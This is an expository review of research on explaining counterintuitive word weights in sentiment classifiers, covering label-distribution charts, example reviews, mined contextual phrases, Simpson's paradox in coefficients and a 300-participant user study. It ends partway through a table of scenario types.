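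These early studies relied mostly on individual examples. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) ran a much larger test with GPT-6 Astra. They trained eight models on data from stroke patients and made 24 copies, each with one deliberate flaw, such as a reversed risk factor. GPT-6 Astra could get predictions from a model but couldn't see its inner workings, and it examined each model three times. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts, and all three misses involved the same flaw, the smallest of the reversals. A program written to detect these kinds of flaw found all 24.

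GPT-6 Astra was far less selective with the eight models that had no planted flaw, reporting at least one problem in 21 of 24 attempts. Liu and Yang also asked it for relationships that a medical expert wouldn't expect. Of the 601 it reported in these eight models, only 11% held up in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of variables. Among those that also passed a statistical check on the training data, 33% held up, about the same as the 30% for a conventional statistical search.

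This result supports Qu and colleagues' decision to check that words were useful to the classifier as well as surprising. A system that chose words only because they were surprising could easily include noise, and users would then get explanations for patterns that don't hold in new texts. But Liu and Yang tested whether the relationships were real, not whether anyone found them surprising, so their study doesn't show how well a current language model can predict what will puzzle a particular user.

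## What do label distributions and example texts tell a user?

Qu and colleagues' pie chart of the label distribution shows how often reviews containing a word are positive, and their example display shows how customers use it. People will often need both to judge a word that is likely to puzzle them. "Money", for instance, counted towards negative, yet customers write "worth the money" as well as "waste of money". People can understand both uses by reading a few reviews of each kind, but they need the pie chart to see which kind is more common, and the pie chart alone doesn't explain why.

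### Counting the labels

The pie chart takes very little work to build. For a word *w*, the program counts the positive and negative training reviews that contain it and calculates

$$P_D(\text{positive} \mid w) = \frac{n_{\text{pos}}(w)}{n_{\text{pos}}(w) + n_{\text{neg}}(w)}$$

In the invented figures used earlier, "problems" appears in 60 positive and 40 negative reviews, so 60% of the pie chart is positive. A review that repeats the word five times still counts once.

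To interpret the 60%, a user has to know what share of all the training reviews are positive. Qu and colleagues trained their classifiers on equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so a word with a share above 50% is evidence of a positive review. But if 80% of the training reviews were positive, a word with a 60% share would be evidence of a negative review, even though most of its pie chart would be positive.

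A pie chart also doesn't show how many reviews it represents, so six positive reviews out of ten look the same as 6,000 out of 10,000. If the labels are balanced and a word has no link to either one, ten reviews that contain it will include six or more positive ones about 38% of the time, but 10,000 reviews will almost never include 6,000 or more.

### The bars in EluciDebug

Qu and colleagues drew on earlier work by Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, whose *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015) describes an interface called EluciDebug. It looks like an email program and sorts messages into hockey and baseball folders. The messages come from 20 Newsgroups, the collection in which "posting" predicted atheism. One panel shows two bars for each word the classifier uses, one per topic, and the taller bar marks the topic where the word is more likely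 to occur. "Canadian" is about twice as likely in hockey messages, while "player" is about equally likely in both. Users can drag a bar to change how much the word counts, and can add or remove words.

These bars show the probability of the word given the topic, and the pie chart shows the reverse, the probability of the label given the word. The two agree if the categories are the same size. With equal numbers of hockey and baseball messages, a word that is twice as likely in hockey messages will have a pie that is two-thirds hockey. But if only one message in five is about hockey, the share is

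$$\frac{0.2 \times 2}{0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1} = \frac{1}{3}$$

"Canadian" is evidence for hockey because it raises the probability of hockey from 20% to 33%, even though its pie chart would be mostly baseball. EluciDebug therefore also includes a bar graph of the folder sizes and an explanation that the classifier combines these sizes with the words.

Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people with little or no programming experience half an hour to make the classifier as accurate as possible, starting from ten labelled messages. Forty used EluciDebug, and the other 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages. Afterwards, everyone saw three short training messages about swimming and tennis and had to say how a classifier trained on them would sort twelve new messages and why, with only the reasons counting towards the score.

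| What decided the classification | With explanations | Without explanations | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words obviously about the topic | 7.3 | 6.7 | 8 |
| Words not normally linked to the topic | 6.8 | 2.8 | 8 |
| Number of messages in each category | 1.8 | 0.6 | 8 |
| Total | 15.8 | 10.4 | 24 |

The total score was 52% higher with explanations, and most of the gain came from words that people wouldn't normally connect with the topic. This is encouraging for explaining counterintuitive words. However, only the people who had used EluciDebug had a sheet during the test with the same kind of bars for the swimming and tennis words, so the score partly measures whether people can read such bars when they are in front of them.

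Category sizes were much harder to understand. The improvement was not statistically significant, and most people in both groups got no questions about them right, even though EluciDebug had displayed the folder sizes. Users of a pie chart may have the same difficulty if the training data are unbalanced, because they too have to compare a word's share with the overall share.

The explanations also helped people improve the classifier, which reached an average F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.77 in the group without explanations. But these classifiers used short lists of words. When Kulesza and colleagues retrained them on every word in the labelled messages, the group without explanations scored higher, 0.94 to 0.87, because its members had labelled 182 messages on average and the EluciDebug users only 47.

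Qu and colleagues' displays have nothing like the draggable bars, so a user who discovered from a pie chart that a classifier relied on "posting" could not correct it. Kulesza and colleagues suspected that this would annoy people, and *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) found some support for this. In that study, some participants saw the three most influential words in each message highlighted, and some could give feedback. When the classifier was about 76% accurate, the explanations made people more frustrated, and those who saw explanations but could not give feedback had an especially bad experience. People were less frustrated with a classifier that was about 95% accurate.

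### When the chart contradicts the coefficient

The bars in EluciDebug can't point the opposite way from the classifier's own weights, because EluciDebug uses naive Bayes, which calculates each word's weight separately from how often the word occurs in each category, plus any adjustment the user makes. Logistic regression fits all the coefficients together, so a word's coefficient depends on which other words tend to appear with it. The pie chart ignores those other words, so it can disagree with the coefficient.

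Take 540 invented reviews, half of them positive, and a model that uses only the words "manual" and "broken":

| Words in the review | Positive | Negative | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| "broken" and "manual" | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| "broken" only | 10 | 80 | 11% |
| "manual" only | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| neither | 200 | 100 | 67% |

"Manual" occurs in 60 positive and 90 negative reviews, so its pie chart is 40% positive and a user would take it for a negative word. But among the reviews with "broken", those that also contain "manual" are more often positive (20% against 11%). The same is true among the reviews without "broken" (80% against 67%). In terms of odds, "manual" goes with a rise from 1 to 8 to 1 to 4 in the first group and from 2 to 1 to 4 to 1 in the second. The odds double both times, which makes the coefficient of "manual" ln 2, or about +0.69. The full model is

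$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln 2 + (\ln 2)\,x_{\text{manual}} - (\ln 16)\,x_{\text{broken}}$$

where each *x* is 1 if the review contains the word and 0 if not. This reproduces all four rows exactly. For a review with both words, for example, the odds are 2 × 2 ÷ 16, or 1 to 4, which is a 20% chance of being positive.

The reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens because two-thirds of the reviews with "manual" also contain "broken", compared with 23% of the others. Perhaps people whose purchase arrives broken tend to look in the manual. The pie chart includes the effect of the breakage in its result for "manual", while the model assigns it to "broken". If "manual" were the only word in the model, its coefficient would be about −0.56, in line with the chart. With balanced training data and a word value of 0 or 1, the coefficient in a one-word model always favors the label that is more common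 in the chart.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. A review that mentions a manual is more likely to be negative than positive. But once you know whether the review contains "broken", finding "manual" in it makes a positive label more likely. A user who asks why the classifier treats "manual" as a positive word, and sees a pie chart of mostly negative reviews, will reasonably suspect a bug.

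Economists have long struggled with the same problem. *Oh No! I Got the Wrong Sign! What Should I Do?* (Kennedy, 2005) collects forty examples of regression results that can look wrong, many of them coefficients with an unexpected sign. In one, researchers recorded which women in a sample smoked and found that the smokers were more likely to be alive twenty years later. This could happen if the non-smokers were mostly older, and the puzzle disappeared once the model included age, which plays the same role here as "broken" does in the reviews.

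In another of Kennedy's examples, a model of house prices gives family rooms a negative coefficient. The model also includes floor area, so the coefficient reflects a comparison between houses of the same size, where a family room leaves less space for other rooms. The negative sign is correct for that comparison, which is narrower than the one the researcher had in mind.

A coefficient can also have an unexpected sign by accident. Kennedy explains that when two inputs rise and fall together, as the prices of coffee and tea do, the data contain little information about their separate effects, and either coefficient can easily have the wrong sign. "Customer" and "service" might behave like this in reviews. Some economists reportedly spent a whole seminar explaining a surprising sign and later discovered that their software had reversed the coding of the outcome. In a text classifier, that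 error would make the pie charts contradict nearly every coefficient, including those of "great" and "terrible", so comparing the charts with the coefficients is a quick way to check for it.

Qu and colleagues cite Kennedy's article, but they don't report how many words in their own study had a pie chart that conflicted with the coefficient. The number was probably small, since people who saw only the pie chart matched the coefficients' signs significantly more often than people who saw no display. Qu and colleagues took the correct answer from the coefficient, so they would have scored anyone who trusted a conflicting chart as wrong.

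An interface could run this comparison for every word and handle the conflicts separately. For "manual", it could replace the single pie chart with the four shares in the table above, which make the positive coefficient fairly easy to understand. This is harder in a real classifier, where the sign of a word's coefficient may depend on dozens of other words and no single split explains it.

### Reading the examples

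Qu and colleagues picked the 25 positive and 25 negative reviews in the example display at random. Random selection works well for a word like "problems". In the figures used earlier, 48 of the 60 positive reviews with "problems" negate it, as in "no problems", and only three of the 40 negative ones do. A user would therefore see "problems" negated in about 20 of the 25 positive reviews and about two of the 25 negative ones, and would probably see the explanation after reading a handful.

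Because the display shows equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, users can't tell from it how common each label is. Suppose that 1,000 positive and 9,000 negative reviews contain a word. The display would show 25 of each, just as it would for a word with 5,000 reviews of each kind. People who saw only the examples gave less extreme ratings of a word's sentiment, and Qu and colleagues suggest this may be because they saw similar amounts of evidence on both sides.

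A designer could instead draw 50 reviews regardless of label. The display would roughly reflect the true proportions, but the first word would have only about five positive examples, which may be too few to show how satisfied customers use it. Keeping the equal lists and adding the counts seems better. Qu and colleagues did this in the version that combined both displays, although it showed the reviews first and people had to switch to the pie chart.

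Random sampling can miss rare uses of a word. If 10% of the positive reviews use a word in a particular way, a sample of 25 of them will contain no example of that use about 7% of the time. If only 2% do, the sample will miss it 60% of the time, and a user would need 149 positive reviews for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

This matters because a fairly rare use can cause all of a word's lean towards one label. Imagine 100 reviews with a word, of which 90 use it neutrally and are evenly split between the labels. If the other ten use it as praise and are all positive, the word's share is 55%. A sample of 25 positive and 25 negative reviews would include four or five of the ten that explain the lean, and the user would have to spot them among about 45 others that offer no clue.

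Fifty reviews are also a lot to read to understand one word. At 50 words each, they would take most readers about ten minutes. Most users will skim, so the first few reviews will influence them more than the rest. Qu and colleagues found that only the example display, when shown without the pie chart, significantly lengthened the task as a whole. Microsoft's design advice on example-based explanations lists both too few and too many examples as common pitfalls.

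Examples can help users understand a conflict like the one over "manual". About 22 of the 25 negative reviews would contain "broken", compared with about eight of the 25 positive ones, so an attentive reader could work out why the pie chart is mostly negative. The positive coefficient would be harder to explain, because it comes from comparing reviews with and without "manual", and the display includes only reviews that contain the word. "Fit" poses the same problem, since satisfied buyers tend not to use the word.

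### Other ways to choose examples

Many interfaces that explain a classifier with examples choose them to explain its prediction about one text, rather than the weight of one word. They often show the text's nearest neighbours, which are the training texts most similar to it. For the review "constant problems, want a refund", a near neighbour might be "stopped working, sent it back for a refund", which doesn't contain "problems". Such examples could persuade a user that the review is negative without explaining why "problems" has a positive weight.

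*Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) used nearest neighbours to explain how a neural network classified handwritten numbers, some of them in Kannada, an Indian script. With each classification, people saw three similar training images, chosen with a method that gives more weight to the features that influence the network's classification. This makes the examples more faithful to the classifier, but people may not see why the images count as similar, which is another pitfall on Microsoft's list.

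Influence-based explanations show the training texts that most affected a prediction. In principle, a researcher could remove one text, retrain the classifier and measure how much the prediction changed. Doing this for each of 200,000 reviews would mean training 200,000 classifiers, so researchers use approximations.

The most influential texts are often unusual ones. During logistic regression training, each review changes the coefficients of its words in proportion to the gap between its label and the probability the model gives it. If the model rates a five-star review 98% likely to be positive, the gap is 0.02. If it rates the review only 10% likely to be positive, the gap is 0.90, and the effect is 45 times as large for the same word values. A list of influential reviews for "problems" might therefore contain one-star reviews that say "no problems at all", perhaps from customers who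 misread the rating scale. Such a list is useful for finding errors in the data but gives a poor idea of how customers normally use the word.

The choice of examples also affects what people think of the system. In *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019) studied 1,150 users of QuickDraw, an online game in which people draw an object and a neural network tries to recognise it. Users saw either normative explanations (training drawings of the object they had been asked to draw) or comparative explanations (similar-looking drawings of other objects). When the network failed to recognise a drawing, people who saw normative explanations felt that they understood the system better and considered it more capable. Comparative explanations did not always improve people's opinions, possibly because they sometimes exposed the network's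 limitations.

These results are about users' impressions, and a user who feels better informed may not be. The comparison is still relevant to word lists because the display that Qu and colleagues built always includes reviews that go against the word's coefficient. For "problems", these are the 25 negative reviews, most of them from customers who did have problems. These reviews may well make the classifier look worse, but users need them to judge the word, because almost any word could look like a sign of a happy customer if the list showed only positive reviews.

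## How are contextual patterns mined from the training texts?

The contextual patterns display helps users find phrases customers write, such as "no more problems", faster than they would by reading 50 reviews. A program searches the training reviews for short phrases that contain the word being explained and make its link to a label clear, then shows a few of the most common ones. Qu and colleagues designed the algorithm for their study.

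### From reviews to candidate phrases

The program runs once for each word and label. For "problems" and the positive label, it works like this:

1. It takes every positive training review that contains "problems".
2. In each review, it builds longer and longer phrases by adding neighbouring words, up to five on the left and five on the right.
3. It gives each phrase to BART, the zero-shot classifier that also estimated what people expect from single words, and gets a probability that the phrase is positive.
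4. It keeps the shortest phrase with a probability above 0.8 as a candidate. Some reviews have no such phrase and contribute nothing.
5. It picks a few candidates to display, starting with the most frequent. After that it looks for phrases that are frequent but differ in meaning from those it has already picked.

Here are the first four steps for six invented positive reviews, with made-up probabilities:

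| Review | Some phrases that fall short | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Fits well, no more problems | more problems (0.06) | no more problems (0.93) |
| No more problems after this | more problems (0.06), problems after (0.05) | no more problems (0.93) |
| Installed it without any problems | any problems (0.22) | without any problems (0.91) |
| No problems at all so far | problems at (0.04) | no problems (0.90) |
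| It solved my problems with glare | my problems (0.10), problems with (0.03) | solved my problems (0.88) |
| I had problems with my old one, this is great | I had problems with my old one this (0.31) | none |

Keeping the shortest phrase lets the program match different reviews. The first two share only "no more problems", and a longer phrase from either would probably be unique. The program leaves out the last review because "great" is seven words to the right of "problems", which is farther than it searches.

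The negative label is much easier to satisfy. BART gives "problems" alone a probability of less than 0.2 of being positive, so its probability of being negative is already above 0.8, and almost any neighbouring word will keep it above 0.8. This probably explains why the negative phrases Qu and colleagues found for "problems" are as plain as "problems with" and "problems since".

### Choosing which phrases to show

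If the program simply showed the most frequent candidates, it would waste space on near-repeats such as "no problems" and "no more problems". Search engines have the same difficulty when their top results repeat each other. In *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, Carbonell and Goldstein (1998) proposed a remedy called maximal marginal relevance. It picks documents one at a time, always taking the one with the highest value of

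$$\lambda\,\text{Sim}_1(D_i, Q) - (1-\lambda)\max_{D_j \in S}\text{Sim}_2(D_i, D_j)$$

where *Q* is the search query, *D*ᵢ is a document that the system hasn't picked yet and *S* is the set it has already picked. Sim₁ measures how well a document matches the query, and Sim₂ measures how similar two documents are. The number λ sets the balance between them. At 1 the formula ranks documents by relevance alone, and at 0 it considers only how different they are. Carbonell and Goldstein recommend starting at about 0.3 to get an overview of a subject, then moving to about 0.7 to concentrate on the important parts.

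Qu and colleagues describe their selection as inspired by this method. They have no search query, so a phrase's frequency takes the place of its relevance. To compare meanings, they use a neural network that turns each phrase into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculate the cosine similarity of two embeddings **a** and **b**:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}$$

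The result is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction, and it is lower for phrases with less similar meanings.

Suppose that 20 of the 60 positive reviews with "problems" from the earlier figures yield "no more problems", which the program picks first. Eight yield no candidate, and the other 32 are divided among three phrases. The table applies the formula to these three phrases, using made-up similarities and each phrase's frequency as a fraction of the top phrase's 20. The scores are negative, but only their order matters.

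| Candidate | Reviews | Similarity to "no more problems" | Score with λ = 0.5 | Score with λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no problems | 16 | 0.92 | −0.060 | −0.404 |
| without any problems | 12 | 0.85 | −0.125 | −0.415 |
| solved my problems | 4 | 0.60 | −0.200 | −0.360 |

With λ at 0.5, the program next picks "no problems", which adds almost nothing. With λ at 0.3, it picks "solved my problems", a different use of the word that occurs in only four reviews. All four phrases would fit on the screen in this example, but a common word could have hundreds of candidates, and then the choice of λ determines which uses people see. Qu and colleagues don't report how they weighed frequency against similarity.

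These are some of the phrases their program found:

| Word | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| problems | without any problems, no more problems | problems since, problems with |
| minutes | installs in minutes, 5 minutes to install | didn't last 5 minutes, broke within minutes |
| star | star product, 5 star, star rating | negative star, half star, one star |
| money | good value for money, worth the money | want my money back, waste of money |

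The display shows up to five phrases for each label, with three sample reviews for each phrase. That is at most 30 reviews, compared with 50 in the example display, and they are already sorted by how customers use the word.

Most of the phrases are clear, but "star rating" and "star product" are not obviously positive. As with single words, a neutral phrase can get a high probability just because "negative" fits it even worse. BART did well when compared with people's judgements, but that comparison covered only single words, so it's less certain how well BART judges phrases.

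The keyword-in-context list, or concordance, is a much older and simpler tool. It prints every occurrence of a word on its own line with a few words on either side. Sorting the lines by the neighbouring word groups repeated phrases together. No language model filters the lines, so the list would include the review about the "old one" that the mining program drops. But users have to find the patterns themselves, and a word that occurs 10,000 times would give them 10,000 lines to look through.

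### How much the nearby words explain

Mining relies on a few nearby words to make a use clear. These are often enough to show contextual polarity, the tone of the phrase that a word appears in. Wilson and colleagues found that features for negation helped most in telling positive uses from negative ones. They also list other expressions that change a word's tone, such as "little threat" and "lack of understanding". In "no one thinks that it's good", "no" is five words before "good", just close enough for the mining program to include it. Nearby words help less with "failed to defeat", which is good or bad news depending on whose side the writer is on.

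A word's usual tone misleads mainly when the word appears in a neutral phrase, and less often when its tone is reversed, as in "no problems". Wilson and colleagues tested a program that assumed every word in news articles had the same tone in context as out of context. It was right 48% of the time. Of its errors, 76% involved positive or negative words in neutral phrases, and only 11% involved words used with the opposite tone. Product reviews also contain such neutral uses, though they are more opinionated than news. Kessler and Schütze (2012), in *Classification of Inconsistent Sentiment Words Using Syntactic Constructions*, collected words whose dictionary tone was the opposite of the sentence's label. In a preliminary check, about half of these words expressed no sentiment. One was "slower", in a positive comment about a camera that was easy to hold steady at "slower shutter speeds".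 A mining program that scores phrases only as positive or negative has no good way to present such a use.

Kessler and Schütze also tried a more flexible kind of pattern. They parsed each sentence to find the grammatical links between its words. A single pattern, such as a noun with "no" attached to it, can then cover "no problems", "no more problems" and "no issues". They trained classifiers to detect when the context reverses a word's tone, and used the results to label sentences from customer reviews. Using grammatical patterns gave an average F1 score of 77.7 out of 100, compared with 75.4 when using the three words on either side. Qu and colleagues' program, by contrast, treats "no problems" and "no more problems" as unrelated strings until the last step, when it may discard one as a repeat.

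One of Kessler and Schütze's example sentences includes "absolutely no problems with battery life". It is plainly positive, but it contains "problems with", which the table above lists for negative reviews. The mining program looks for negative phrases only in negative reviews and doesn't check how often they occur in positive ones.

### Explaining pairs of words

Another way to bring in context is to measure how pairs of words work together inside the classifier. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) developed a method for this, called Integrated Hessians, in *Explaining Explanations*. It extends Integrated Gradients, which moves step by step from a blank input to the real one and adds up how much each word changes the classifier's score along the way. Integrated Hessians applies the same procedure to the result, to find out how much one word affects the importance of another. For two different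 words *i* and *j*, the interaction is

$$\Gamma_{ij} = \Delta_i\,\Delta_j\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 st\,f_{ij}(x' + st\,\Delta)\,ds\,dt$$

where *f* is the classifier's score, *x′* is the blank input, Δ is the real input minus the blank one, and *s* and *t* run from 0 to 1. The second derivative of *f* with respect to the two words, written *f*ᵢⱼ, measures how the effect of one word changes as the other is added. The integrals add this up along the path, with more weight towards the real input.

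In logistic regression the log-odds are a weighted sum, so this derivative is always zero. The method would therefore detect no interaction between "no" and "problems" in the classifiers that Qu and colleagues trained, even if they had left "no" in the reviews.

Measuring the interactions between words in the classifier itself is much more informative about neural networks. Janizek and colleagues compared two networks on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a pre-trained language model adapted to film reviews, was 98.2% confident that the sentence was positive, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. A simpler network trained from scratch was 97.6% confident that the sentence was negative, and it had mostly learned negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". Mined phrases can't reveal this difference, because they would be the same for any two classifiers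 trained on the same reviews.

Pairs of words can't capture every contextual pattern. Wilson and colleagues mention "not only good but amazing", where "not" doesn't reverse "good" because "only" comes between them. Suppose a model gives every pair of words a fixed weight, and "not" with "good" counts as negative. The pair "not" and "only" would need a positive weight to cancel this out, but a negative weight in "not only bad but awful". No fixed weight can do both, so the model needs to treat at least three words as a group.

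The number of word groups to check grows quickly with group size. A review of 100 words has 4,950 pairs, 161,700 groups of three and about 3.9 million groups of four. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids testing them all by assuming that only a few groups matter and hiding carefully chosen sets of words to find them. It can handle about 1,000 inputs. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words one at a time mark both "never" and "fails" as positive, which would puzzle most readers, while SPEX attributes the positive effect to the two words together. SPEX still has to run the model tens of thousands of times. *ProxySPEX* (2025) needs only about a tenth as many runs because it uses the fact that when a large group matters, smaller groups within it usually matter too.

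These newer methods weaken Qu and colleagues' objection that interactions resolve little beyond simple cases such as negation, because that objection was about pairwise interactions. But they still explain only one text at a time. A user needs to see the training data to understand why "minutes" is a good sign for car products and a bad one for pet products, because no single review can show this.

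### Plausible phrases and faithful explanations

The main weakness of mined phrases is that they can be plausible (make sense to people) without being faithful (reflecting what the classifier does). Kang and colleagues measure faithfulness by hiding random words and checking how well an explanation predicts the model's new outputs. A list of mined phrases makes no such predictions. The classifiers in the 2024 study worked with single words and never used the phrases. The program selects phrases that BART rates as clearly positive or negative, and BART played no part in training the classifiers.

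This could hide the kind of fault a user needs to find. For example, 1,000 positive reviews might contain "problems", 900 of them from a promotion in which the seller's template ended with "contact us about any problems". The word's positive weight would then be mostly an artefact of the template. BART would probably not rate the template's phrase as clearly positive, so the program would leave it out. It might instead show "no more problems", from 30 of the other reviews, giving the user a sensible explanation that has little to do with the weight.

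At least for ordinary words, the phrases can explain why the classifier learned a particular weight, such as the positive one for "problems", because the program counts them in the same reviews that the classifier learned from. They don't describe how the classifier calculates a prediction. Interactions have the opposite limitation. Janizek and colleagues warn that theirs describe causes within the model, which may not match what produced the data.

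The reply works only if the phrases account for a good part of the word's lean, which a developer can test by removing the reviews that contain them. In the earlier figures for "problems", removing the 51 reviews that negate the word changes its coefficient in the one-word model from +0.45 to −1.08, so the negated phrases fully explain the positive sign. In the example of the seller's template, removing the 30 reviews with "no more problems" would hardly change the coefficient, which would show that the phrase was not the real reason for the lean. Qu and colleagues don't report a test of this kind.

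Dropping BART and relying on statistics alone would let in many irrelevant patterns. Kessler and Schütze had a program pick the 70 grammatical patterns most strongly associated with reversed words, and only 20 of them actually reversed a word's tone. A filter for meaning removes much of this noise. A display could keep the filter and add a short, separate list of the most frequent phrases that failed it, where users would easily notice the seller's template.

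### Patterns without counts

When Qu and colleagues showed the patterns without the pie chart, they left out how many reviews contained each phrase. Users couldn't tell which label was more common, just as they couldn't from the equal lists of examples. This may be why people who saw only the patterns or only the examples gave fewer extreme ratings.

The version that combined the patterns with the pie chart did include the number of reviews for each phrase. These counts are useful but can be too low, because the program treats similar phrases as separate and then drops some of them. If it drops "no problems" as a near-repeat of "no more problems", the 16 reviews that contain it disappear from the display, and negation looks less common than it is. Adding the counts of near-repeats to the phrase that represents them would fix this.

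Each count also needs a total and a comparison with the other label. "No more problems: 20 of 60 positive reviews, 1 of 40 negative reviews" would be much more informative than "20 reviews", and the same format would make it clear if a phrase like "problems with" were common under both labels. The display could state how many reviews contain none of the phrases shown. With the seller's template, that might be 970 of the 1,000 positive reviews, a clear sign that those phrases are not the main reason for the word's weight.

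## Do these displays help people judge counterintuitive words?

Qu and colleagues tested the three displays in an online experiment with 300 people. The pie chart made people better at telling whether a word predicted positive or negative reviews. The phrases made them better at describing how customers use the word, and so did the reviews, though less consistently. People who saw the pie chart with reviews or phrases also had a better opinion of the system. Qu and colleagues conclude that designers should combine displays. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks because they report no direct comparison between the combinations and the single displays.

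### Six groups and 200 words

The participants came from Prolific, a website for paid research studies. They were 183 women, 116 men and one person who did not report a gender, aged 18 to 63, and each received $6. All had completed at least 100 tasks, with an acceptance rate of 95% or more. Each person first judged ten words by intuition alone, which gave the researchers human scores to compare with BART's.

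Qu and colleagues then randomly assigned people to six groups of 50. The groups covered every combination of pie chart or no pie chart with reviews, phrases or neither.

| | Without pie chart | With pie chart |
|---|---|---|
| No texts | Baseline | Distribution |
| 25 positive and 25 negative reviews | Examples | Examples + distribution |
| Up to five phrases for each label | Patterns | Patterns + distribution |

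The combined versions differed from the single ones in the chart and in showing how many reviews contained the word or each phrase.

The words came from the classifiers for car products, electronics, pet supplies, home and kitchen goods, and sports and outdoor equipment. The 40 words for each kind of product formed ten sets of four, each with two words that predicted positive reviews and two that predicted negative ones. In each of the six groups, exactly one person judged each set, so every group judged the same 200 words. Because the sets were balanced, someone who answered "positive" every time would get two of the four right, no better than guessing.

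### The questions and the scoring

For each word, participants answered a series of questions, with any displays beside them:

1. They moved a slider between "very negative" and "very positive" to show which sentiment the word conveyed. The slider had no midpoint, so even people with no idea had to choose a side.
2. They listed scenarios in which a customer might use the word to convey that sentiment. These could be phrases, sentences or explanations.
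3. They rated their confidence in these two answers from 1 to 5.
4. They answered yes or no to whether an AI system should treat the word as strong evidence of the sentiment they had chosen.
5. They rated their confidence in that answer.

A sentiment judgement was correct if it matched the sign of the word's coefficient. On the evidence question the correct answer was always "yes", because every word had passed an ablation test, but participants did not know this. Qu and colleagues also gave credit for a "yes" only if the person had chosen the right sentiment. The evidence score is therefore the product of two things:

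$$P(\text{both right}) = P(\text{sentiment right}) \times P(\text{"yes"} \mid \text{sentiment right})$$

In the baseline group, people judged sentiment correctly half the time, and in half of those cases they also answered "yes" to the word being strong evidence, which gives an evidence score of 25%. If a display raised sentiment accuracy to 70% and people still answered "yes" in half of the correct cases, the evidence score would rise to 35%. A higher evidence score can therefore result from better sentiment judgements alone, even if people are no more willing to call a word strong evidence once they have its sentiment right.

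### What the displays improved

Qu and colleagues compared each of the other five groups with the baseline group. They called a difference significant if *p* was below .05, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than once in 20 times. The table shows where each display led to a significant change:

| Group | More correct on sentiment | Higher evidence score | More valid scenarios | Longer on sentiment question | Longer on all questions |
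|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Patterns | Yes | No (*p* = .056) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Distribution | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Examples + distribution | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Patterns + distribution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All three groups with the pie chart improved on both sentiment and evidence, and neither of the groups without it did. This makes sense because the larger slice of the chart nearly always gives the answer to the sentiment question, while the equal lists in the example display give no such clue.

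The patterns' benefit for sentiment is harder to explain, since they also came without counts when shown alone. Perhaps the mining program sometimes finds several clear phrases for one label and few for the other, and people take the longer list as a hint. A phrase such as "no more problems" may also have been enough to change the minds of people who had thought only of complaints.

The baseline percentages are the only ones that Qu and colleagues state in figures. The rest appear as bars without printed values, so it takes some arithmetic to see how large the effects must have been. Each group made 200 judgements. If these were independent and about half were correct, the standard error of the difference between two groups would be

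$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} = 0.05$$

or 5 percentage points. A difference has to be about twice its standard error to be significant, so the four displays that improved sentiment judgements probably raised accuracy from 50% to at least 60%. That is a useful gain. It also means that the examples could have raised accuracy to 57% without the difference counting as significant. The true threshold is probably a little higher than 10 points, because each person judged four words and a careful person tends to do well on all of them.

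The same kind of estimate suggests that the result for patterns on the evidence score (*p* = .056) would correspond to a rise from 25% to about 34%. The data would be compatible with anything from no gain to a gain of about 18 points. Qu and colleagues reasonably call this result marginal, but it is not evidence that patterns fail to help.

The examples group has the opposite combination, a significantly higher evidence score without a significant gain in sentiment accuracy. Two modest increases could produce this. If sentiment accuracy rose from 50% to 55%, and the share of "yes" answers among the correct judgements rose from 50% to 62%, the evidence score would rise from 25% to 34%. The gain in sentiment accuracy would be too small to reach significance, while the gain in the evidence score would just reach it. So the reviews may have made people more willing to accept a word as strong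 evidence, while giving them little help in judging which sentiment the word indicated.

### The scenarios people listed

Participants listed 3,447 scenarios, almost three per word. A valid scenario had to fit product reviews, contain the word and match the sentiment the participant had chosen. Each participant's score was the share of their scenarios that were valid, so someone who listed only one scenario, a valid one, scored 100%, while someone who listed three valid scenarios and one invalid one scored 75%.

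Because of the last of the three conditions, this score measures whether people can give a sensible use of the word for the side they picked, not whether they worked out why the coefficient has its sign. For example, a participant who decided that "problems" was a negative word and wrote "had problems with the zipper" would have a valid scenario, even though the classifier links the word to positive reviews.

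People who saw reviews or phrases could also copy one, such as "no more problems", into their answer with little insight into the word. Still, finding the right phrase is part of understanding a word, and the distribution group saw no reviews or phrases that could help them do this. That group judged sentiment better than the baseline group but was not significantly more likely to list valid scenarios.

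The result for the examples + distribution group is harder to explain. This group saw the same kind of review lists as the examples group, and saw them by default, but its scenarios were not significantly better than the baseline group's. Perhaps people who could get the answer from the chart read fewer reviews. The difference between the two groups may also be due to chance, with one falling just above the significance threshold and the other just below. Qu and colleagues infer from the results for the two combinations that grouped examples have a greater effect than ungrouped ones, but chance could easily produce this difference, so it is weak evidence for that.

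Qu and colleagues also sorted the scenarios by the kind of reasoning in them:

| Kind of scenario | Number | What participants did |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete example | 3,030 | Gave a phrase or sentence with the word that carries the sentiment |
| Semantic | 347 | Described the word's meaning or typical use |
| Pragmatic | 56 | Considered why a customer would mention the thing at all |
| Lexical | 11 | Pointed to the word's grammar, such as its tense or number |
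| Label share only | 3 | Cited the majority label in the chart |

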